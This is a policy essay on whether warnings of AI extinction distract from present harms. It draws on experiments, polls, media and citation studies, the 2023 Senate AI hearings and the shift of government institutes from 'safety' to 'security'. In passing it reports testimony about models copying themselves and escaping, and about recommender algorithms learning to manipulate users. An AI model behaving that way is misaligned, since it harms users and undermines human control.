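The reconstruction gives little space to the simplest mechanism, which is that people can attend to only so much at once. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes this its central argument. Three of them are academics in Montreal and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. They think most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere but have overlooked the side effects of doing so, and they accuse no one of bad faith.

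They argue that governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only some of the possible dangers, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to gather on a single subject. Extinction draws attention especially well, because anyone who treats it as an infinite loss can make it outweigh every other problem, however improbable it is. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Rules written for a rogue superintelligence may suit other problems badly. Limits on releasing models openly, for example, could make AI systems less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

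They object specifically to making extinction risk a "global priority", the 2023 statement's phrase. They want some research on it to continue and concede that the subject has drawn policymakers' attention to AI safety. But they claim that putting existential risk first may weaken efforts against known harms, while "the converse is not true".

Finite attention alone cannot produce that asymmetry, since an hour spent on discrimination is also an hour not spent on extinction. They also need to show a difference in side benefits. They argue that work on present problems, such as manipulation by chatbots, also helps prevent a later catastrophe. Yet they say that some research on existential risk would bring immediate benefits too, so the asymmetry is a matter of degree.

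Even if talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms, that is a mistake only if extinction is improbable enough. Richards and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely, partly because AI depends on people for power, chips and maintenance. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can disagree with them without treating extinction as infinitely bad, because the expected loss in a population of eight billion would be eight million lives. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about probability. Whether attention shifts at all is a separate question, and the answer may differ for public concern, press coverage, research and lawmakers' time.

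### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

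Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

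Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed up likelihood and impact, so Study 2 asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

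| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
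| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing existential harm. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only rating that fell was in Study 2, where readers expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and this drop just missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and found no such drop. Its participants also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely.

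This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightening stories about extinction make people care less about discrimination or fake news. It is weaker evidence against other versions. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics have years of coverage in mind. Participants also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could give both a nine without choosing between them. The earlier studies included rankings and a petition, but the article's conclusion rests on the ratings. The samples came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and none of the experiments was about legislators or funders, who do have to choose between risks.

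Opinion polls cover a longer period, although they can't separate the effect of extinction talk from that of everything else in the news. Pew Research Center asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of the letters, and was 52% again in June 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five recent surveys. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the wording affected the answers. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

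General questions about AI's risks don't reveal which risk people have in mind, so a Democrat worried about jobs and a Republican worried about extinction would give the same answer. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, for example, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

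Polls that ask about particular risks are more useful here. Warnings about extinction were loud in September 2026, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A CBS News poll from the same month, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that people were concerned about jobs, hopeful about science, and more inclined to slow AI down than to stop it. So fear of extinction had become common without replacing the other fears, though no poll can rule out that those fears might have been stronger if nobody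 had mentioned extinction.

### Press coverage

Critics often blame journalists for the attention that extinction gets. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured that attention in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described effects of AI from a set of 42,853 and to summarise each harm in one sentence. This produced 47,731 statements of harm from 16,312 articles. The model then gave each statement one label from a list.

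Existential risks accounted for 1,647 statements, or 3.45%. The share of articles that mentioned an existential risk at least once was higher, at 7.24%, because one article can mention many harms. What the researchers call societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, appeared in 32.9%. Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1% of articles against 6.8%).

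The labels are imperfect. The printed instructions define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the definition of another category. The mistake seems to have had little effect. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 statements by hand and put 38 (3.6%) in the existential category. GPT-4o found 95% of those, though a quarter of the statements it labelled existential belonged in other categories. A larger problem is that the category combines extinction with loss of control, while help with biological weapons, a possible route to extinction, counts under "content safety".

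By this count, existential risk took up too little of the coverage to have displaced much of the rest. But a count treats a passing mention the same as a front-page story. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarming coverage often raised existential themes, so the subject may have been more prominent than its 3.45% suggests. Allaham and colleagues also left out paywalled outlets. Because they pooled all 34 months, their figures can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when extinction entered the news in the spring of 2023, as the distraction argument predicts.

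### Research effort

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard any whose main subject was neither. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

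"Safety" here covers much more than extinction. The keywords include "existential risk" and "loss of control", but also "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "testing". The instructions to the language model included an example of a safety paper, which was about a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content. Much of this work deals with systems already in use.

The headline figure may also overstate the gap. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched both lists. Most of the concentration in the links between the two fields comes from the way co-authorship works in general. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, which makes the connection look fragile, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random.

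None of this shows that safety research has crowded out ethics research, meaning that there would be more ethics research if there were less safety research. Researchers in two fields may seldom write papers together even when neither field takes resources from the other. Testing for crowding out would require tracking grants, jobs and doctoral places over several years to see whether ethics lost any as money for safety grew. The nearly equal numbers of papers give no sign that ethics research has declined, though about 1,350 of the 6,442 papers came from two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the dispute about distraction helps to keep the fields apart, but they did not test this.

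### What experts disagree about

If much of the dispute is about probability, it helps to know why experts disagree about the future. Koçak and colleagues analysed arguments from 493 podcast episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Their language models extracted the arguments and supplied premises that speakers had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The researchers call a disagreement a "root" disagreement if it does not depend on another one.

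On extinction, most of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Pessimists tended to argue that AI systems develop abilities and goals that no one can foresee. Optimists tended to reply that progress will be gradual, or that people design AI and it lacks the drives evolution gave animals.

The dispute about jobs was even more about the future. Forecasts made up 48% of its root disagreements, causes 38% and values only 7%. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread without government action and whether the disruption calls for an urgent response. People who argue that talk of extinction is a distraction usually contrast speculative dangers with known ones, and count job losses as known. Some workers have already lost work to AI, but the scale of the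 problem is a forecast, as it is for extinction.

Few of the disagreements were about values, which suggests that experts who agreed on the probabilities would have less reason to accuse one another of distraction. That may not hold for everyone. Bristow and colleagues thought the ethics and alignment camps differ in whose interests they put first, and a podcast that leans towards science and technology may have had few guests who make the distraction argument.

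### Lawmakers' time

The critics' most serious charge is that talk of extinction delays laws against present harms, but none of these studies measures how legislators spend their time. Richards and colleagues are surely right that a legislature can hold only so many hearings and votes. But an hour on extinction could replace an hour on farming or transport rather than an hour on discrimination, and a hearing prompted by fear of extinction might make members more interested in AI's other problems.

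Swoboda and colleagues give examples of governments that went on acting against present harms, but these do not show how much more those governments would have done without the talk of extinction. They concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, and defend the choice because international meetings suit global dangers, much as climate summits deal with warming and leave habitat loss to others. That is a fair reason for the agenda, but it does not show what the ministers and officials involved would otherwise have worked on.

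A proper test would sort hearings, bills and amendments by the risk they address, before and after the spring of 2023, and compare the results with those from a legislature where extinction hardly came up. It would have to measure the hours spent on present harms as well as their share of the total. If a committee spent nine of its ten hours on AI discussing present harms one year, and 24 of 40 the next, their share would fall from 90% to 60% even though the time spent on them more than doubled. More direct evidence would be a negotiation in which legislators gave up a clause on discrimination to save one on catastrophic harm.

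## The US Senate hearings of 2023

In May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee began a series of hearings on AI. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, ran them with its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. Blumenthal wanted the hearings to lead to a law. At the first two, in May and July, nearly everyone agreed that Congress should act, but there was much less agreement about which danger it should address.

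### How extinction became unemployment

Three witnesses testified at the hearing of 16 May: Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, whose main worry was unreliable systems with too much access. Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his voice reading a statement ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms that had already occurred, from housing discrimination to impersonation fraud, and said perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs.

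Senator Richard Blumenthal returned to jobs in his first round of questions, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He reminded Altman of having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared Blumenthal's.

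Altman answered about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Montgomery also talked about jobs and IBM's training courses. Marcus said that artificial general intelligence would eventually replace a large share of human work, perhaps in 50 years. He added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley took over the questioning.

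Blumenthal took a quotation about extinction to be about job loss, a reading that does not fit its source. The quotation comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post that Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, according to *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts*, a copy on the forum LessWrong. In the next sentence of the post, Altman says that an engineered virus is a more certain threat but, unlike superhuman intelligence, is unlikely to destroy every human. Altman could easily have corrected Blumenthal, but his first answer accepted the change of subject, his second was vague enough to cover almost any harm, and nobody asked whether he still believed what he had written.

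John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone, and asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed safety standards aimed at that hypothesis, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". That was a test for loss of control, although Kennedy had described people using AI to kill.

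The discussion then moved away from the subject. Near the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman said it had been appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks. At this hearing, at least, talk of extinction did not displace discussion of present harms.

### Many risks and one licence

The senators' worries ranged widely, and the witnesses answered some of them much more fully than others.

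| Risk | Example from a senator | What witnesses proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Amy Klobuchar: asked for a tweet about a crowded polling place, ChatGPT sent voters to an invented address | Altman: labels on AI-generated content, and monitoring by companies. Montgomery: disclosure of an algorithm's data and performance. Marcus: access for scientists |
| Copyright | Marsha Blackburn: ChatGPT wrote a song in the style of Garth Brooks | Altman: artists should have control and share the profits, by some means still to be found |
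| Privacy | Jon Ossoff: the United States has no national privacy law | Altman: a right to keep one's data out of training, and easy deletion. Montgomery: filtering personal information out of training data |
| Jobs | Blumenthal: the displacement of millions of workers | Altman: action, mostly by government. Montgomery: training in new skills |
| Children | Ossoff: companies design products to hold children's attention | Altman: safer design, and rules on how systems respond when they could influence a user |
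| Weapons | Lindsey Graham: a drone that selects its own target | Altman: "I think we shouldn't allow that" |

Licensing attracted the most attention of the proposed remedies. Altman had suggested it in his opening statement for models above some threshold of capability. Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, took up the idea after describing a mother who could not sue a social media company over the bullying that drove her child to suicide. He compared AI to nuclear power, which nobody may produce without a licence, and Altman agreed. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, wanted an agency to deal with privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation. He made the same comparison, and Altman called it "a great analogy".

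Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, separated these ideas by asking how a licence would protect the country from harmful content, such as the viral fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest. Altman replied that such images should carry a label. Hirono pointed out that a label did not require a licensing scheme. Altman then explained that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time.

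Graham and Welch were thinking of harms they knew from social media, while Altman was thinking of systems that did not yet exist. All three could support a licence without agreeing on its purpose. A licence might help with both problems if its conditions covered both, since companies would have to comply or risk losing it. But a company could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still sell a model that replaces clerks and imitates singers.

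Altman's threshold for licensing was also unsettled. When Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed him on which capabilities should require a licence, Altman named the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people. The second would probably have covered models already on sale. Altman had earlier told Hawley that the power of such models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited research in which chatbots changed people's opinions.

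Marcus also wanted an agency, but for a different purpose. He proposed a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration's before any product reached about 100 million people, followed by monitoring and a power to recall products. He was as concerned about unreliable existing systems as about future ones, so the reviews would have started at once.

Montgomery rejected a new agency, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. IBM wanted what she called "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. This approach works well for discrimination because, as she said, a lender that discriminates with the help of an AI tool is already responsible for the result. Hirono objected that the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to sort systems by use. Rules based on use would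 also fail to cover a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened in the summer of 2026.

Hawley distrusted agencies, which he said usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He preferred to let people sue. Marcus thought litigation would be too slow, and Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress. Lawsuits can compensate someone who received false medical advice, but they offer little protection against a disaster that leaves nobody able to sue or the company unable to pay.

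### The July hearing

The witnesses on 25 July were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains much more about catastrophe, and the witnesses distinguished more carefully between the ways it could happen.

Amodei divided the risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy breaches and misinformation were already present. Misuse of AI in science and engineering would come next, and models acting on their own might threaten humanity later. He concentrated on misuse in biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying the steps in making a biological weapon that require knowledge not found in textbooks or on Google. Existing models could supply some of that knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei thought there was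 a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years.

Bengio distinguished harm that people cause maliciously from harm that follows when a system develops strategies at odds with human values. He asked governments to consider who has access to a system, whether it does what people intend, how intelligent it is and how much it can affect. Access bears most directly on misuse, and whether the system does what people intend bears most directly on loss of control. Russell said that bias, disinformation and lost jobs were well-recognised risks, but that most of his own work concerned control. As an example, he said that companies had trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms had learned to do so by manipulating users.

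Blumenthal still conflated the claims. In his opening remarks he described the public's fear of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and in the same sentence mentioned viruses that people might engineer on purpose. He later told the witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, and linked it to pandemics and toxic chemicals. He had applied to superhuman AI a timeline close to Amodei's forecast for biological misuse. Amodei expected truly autonomous models to take longer, though perhaps not much longer, and Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and could be "a couple of decades". Blumenthal did now name extinction and unemployment as separate dangers, "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

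The witnesses again proposed shared remedies for different risks, but this time they explained how one scheme could serve several purposes. Amodei described compulsory testing as a "scaffolding". A regulator could begin with one test and add others for misinformation, help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Each risk would be judged on its own evidence, so a model that passed one test could fail another. Russell wanted regulators to recall any system that broke a rule, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists to build a weapon. These are better reasons for grouping risks than the general enthusiasm for a licence at the May hearing. Neither scheme would have addressed Hawley's complaint that Kenyan contractors who screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT had earned an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

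Accounts of the hearing emphasized different topics. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), began with the influence of large technology companies, supply chains and jobs sent abroad. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, put election security first. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the hearing's discussion of existential risk and mentioned privacy, misinformation and jobs as "other topics".

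### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The first product of the hearings was a narrow bill. Witnesses had agreed in May that Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, should not protect AI companies. Blumenthal and Hawley then introduced a bill to deny them that protection, and Blumenthal said in July that they had based it on this testimony.

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that their larger plan came out on 8 September 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts: licensing by an independent body, legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Much of this had come up at the hearings, where Hawley argued for lawsuits, Altman argued for licences, and all three witnesses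 in July supported a duty to report incidents. None of the five headings concerns jobs, although Blumenthal had called job loss his biggest nightmare and had read that fear into Altman's words.

The licensing clause joined two proposals that the witnesses had presented as alternatives. In the text published by Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The first category follows Altman's proposal to regulate models by what they can do, and the second follows IBM's proposal to regulate them by how people use them. Companies in both categories would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report incidents. The clause named GPT-4 as an example, although Altman had told Hirono that he did not want licences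 for existing models.

A single licence for both kinds of system is defensible, since any regulator would want test results and incident reports. But the tests and reports would have to cover different things. A police force needs to know how often a face-recognition system picks the wrong person, and for which groups, while a general-purpose model needs to be tested for what an unknown user could do with it. The framework left such details for later. CSET said that Congress would have to define the key elements before anyone could license companies, and the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* asked for specific criteria for which systems counted as high-risk.

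Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, still classed the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* as a proposal, based on a copy collected in September 2024.

### What a study of the hearings found

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings in the series, which ran until September 2024 and produced about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped statements by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead. Senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet, but in July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

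Leach argues that promises of future benefits push present harms aside, whereas the usual distraction argument blames talk of extinction. The first two transcripts only partly support Leach's claim, because senators spent much of their time on present harms. Leach also says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow development or limit the companies' power. Both opposed a pause, but they supported licensing, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a licence.

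Her study does not count how often each risk came up. *Regulating AI* (2026) made such a count for reports by US state committees on AI, recording every explicit risk and matching each one to a standard list. It counted a risk however briefly a report mentioned it. By that rule, the May hearing would count as raising extinction as soon as Blumenthal read out Altman's sentence, even though the conversation that followed was about jobs. A useful count of Senate hearings would also have to record the witnesses' answers.

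The witnesses at the last hearing included people from both sides of the argument over the open letters. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff, and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

### Why no law followed

One explanation is that the agreement was shallow. Blumenthal closed the July hearing by celebrating "bipartisan unanimity" that the country needed federal guidance. Yet Altman wanted licences for future systems, Marcus wanted reviews of current ones, IBM wanted no new agency and Hawley preferred the courts. They could all support regulation as long as nobody had to specify which systems it covered. Blumenthal himself had warned in May that Congress needed more than "the words or the concepts, licensing, new agency".

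The other explanation is that Congress would have stalled whatever anyone said about AI. Hawley complained in July of "absolutely zero movement" on serious legislation about large technology companies, despite years of talk. The dispute about extinction has no bearing on privacy law, yet Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, said in May that Congress had still failed to deliver the privacy rules companies had been asking for. A group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, left most of the drafting of an AI law to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. More frameworks have appeared since, and Roll Call described a 269-page House draft on model safety and the workforce as one more addition to "the growing ranks".

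The second explanation is stronger, since Congress also failed to act where the problem was clearer and the industry was willing. Confusion about risks may have made a bill harder to write, but there is no evidence from the hearings that it stopped one. Its effect is clearer in the framework, where the senators put two different kinds of system under one licence and postponed deciding which systems would need it.

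## From AI safety to AI security in government bodies and orders

While Congress held hearings, governments acted on their own authority. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute around the same time. By June 2025 both governments had removed "safety" from their institute's name. They also dropped some of the risks that officials had grouped under that word and kept others under the heading of "security".

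### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023. They began with AI already in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and affirmed the need to address fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. In a separate paragraph on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, they named two sources of danger, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

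The governments grouped misuse with loss of control because, they said, nobody fully understands what these models can do, but they still named each danger separately. Some of the press was less careful. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", which makes a warning about very large harm sound much more like one about extinction.

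Before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals objected to its focus in an open letter to Sunak. They said he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and given too much attention to remote existential risks. They wanted the agenda to include harms such as people being fired by an algorithm and lenders profiling applicants by postcode.

The declaration partly supports the critics. One paragraph calls present harms such as discrimination "critically important" and urgent, but the programme of work at the end concerns only frontier AI. The signatories promised to build shared evidence about its risks, develop tests and support a research network. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) likewise describes the summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. But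 the critics' description of frontier risks as remote and existential doesn't fit the declaration well, because the declaration lists misuse first and singles out cyber-attacks, which were not a remote risk in 2023.

### How "safety" came to cover so much

The phrase "AI safety" spread in about 2014 among researchers who feared that an advanced AI would develop goals hostile to humanity. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces how its meaning grew. When police forces, lenders and employers adopted AI, ethicists drew attention to bias. Then chatbots trained on most of the internet began to repeat its lies and insults, and companies added "guardrails", partial fixes meant to reduce such output. By 2024 "safety" could refer to preventing an AI takeover, withholding instructions for a bioweapon, labelling a poisonous mushroom correctly or showing professionals of more than one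 skin colour.

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was similarly broad, covering bias, fraud and lost jobs. The first of its eight principles required AI to be "safe and secure", which officials were to establish through reliable and standardised evaluations.

The grouping had practical reasons. A company can use much the same training to make a model refuse to give a nerve gas recipe or write a racist joke, and often the same staff work on both. But the two are far apart politically, because hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help with nerve gas, while Americans disagree bitterly about what it should say on race, gender or a disputed election.

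Guardrails could also cause embarrassing errors. Google's Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures, and Axios describes how a developer who overcorrects for all-white images might end up with an all-Black portrait of America's founding fathers. Many on the right took such results as proof that the large AI companies were "woke". Elon Musk led an effort to redefine safety as removing such guardrails, and argued that AI should not be "taught to lie". Musk also thinks AI could end in doom, so he was attacking one kind of safety while warning that another was lacking.

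Other opponents made no such distinction. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, put Biden's whole order seventh on a list of 57 "censorship initiatives". The group later complained in *Initiative #7* (2025) that the Trump administration had "simply rebranded" the US institute instead of dismantling it. Someone can object to a chatbot's politics and still want the government to test whether it helps people make weapons. Because both concerns went by the same name, a complaint about chatbots' politics became a reason to close the institute responsible for weapons testing.

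### The Paris summit

France hosted the third summit in the series in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He warned Europeans against excessive regulation and promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and never become a tool for censorship.

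Vance did not say which safety claim he rejected. His complaint about regulation applied equally to rules against catastrophic misuse and rules against discrimination, but his complaint about censorship applied only to what chatbots say. He accepted without reservation the claim that authoritarian governments would steal American AI or use it for military and surveillance purposes. The Trump administration relied on that claim sixteen months later.

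The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but for different reasons. Britain's explanation was almost the opposite of Vance's message. The government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security. Even so, the two refusals looked like a joint rejection of safety.

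### Two institutes with new names

Days later, on 14 February, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle gave a speech in Munich the same day. On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

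| Risk | British press release | Kyle's speech | US statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Cyber-attacks | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Included, with a new criminal misuse team | Included | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Speech | Ruled out | Ruled out | "Censorship" condemned |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Kept | Not mentioned |
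| Foreign AI systems | Not mentioned | Tests of models from any country | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence |

Bias is the clearest loss from the change of name. When the British government launched its institute in 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias and might leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had never done much about bias, and in renaming it the government mainly dropped its promise to examine the subject.

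Loss of control remained a government concern in Britain, although the press release suggested otherwise. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI". But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He called losing control of advanced systems "catastrophic" and said it should be avoided "at all costs". He also cited a warning in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In the same speech he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", distancing himself from the people known for warning about loss of control while keeping their claim in the institute's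 remit.

The American statement is harder to interpret. Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but then told CAISI to test AI against national security standards. Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control was easier to exclude by that test in June 2025 than after the incidents of summer 2026. He also gave CAISI jobs that have little to do with any danger from AI, such as guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Even so, FedScoop judged that the centre's primary role was "more or less the same" as before, since it would still evaluate models and deal with the industry.

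In the United States, the change of president explains most of this shift, leaving a smaller role for the confusion over "safety". Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January, before the Paris summit. In Britain, the government was looking for economic growth, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. The best evidence that the American argument about censorship reached Britain is Kyle's assurance that his scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias. He had little reason to say this about a team that tests models for weapons knowledge unless he expected someone to suspect it of policing opinions.

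"Security" also has several meanings. Kyle used it for protecting the public from criminals, hostile states and uncontrolled AI. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, uses "AI security" for such things as protecting AI systems from cyber-attacks. A government's security also depends on whether its own AI is reliable. When Britain's institute announced a partnership with defence scientists, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so using them in defence could itself endanger national security.

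### Executive Order 14409

A year later the Trump administration had its own reason to look at models before their release. Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that it had alarmed officials and Wall Street, according to a CNN report in Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. The White House called off a signing ceremony in May hours before it was due to start, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026.

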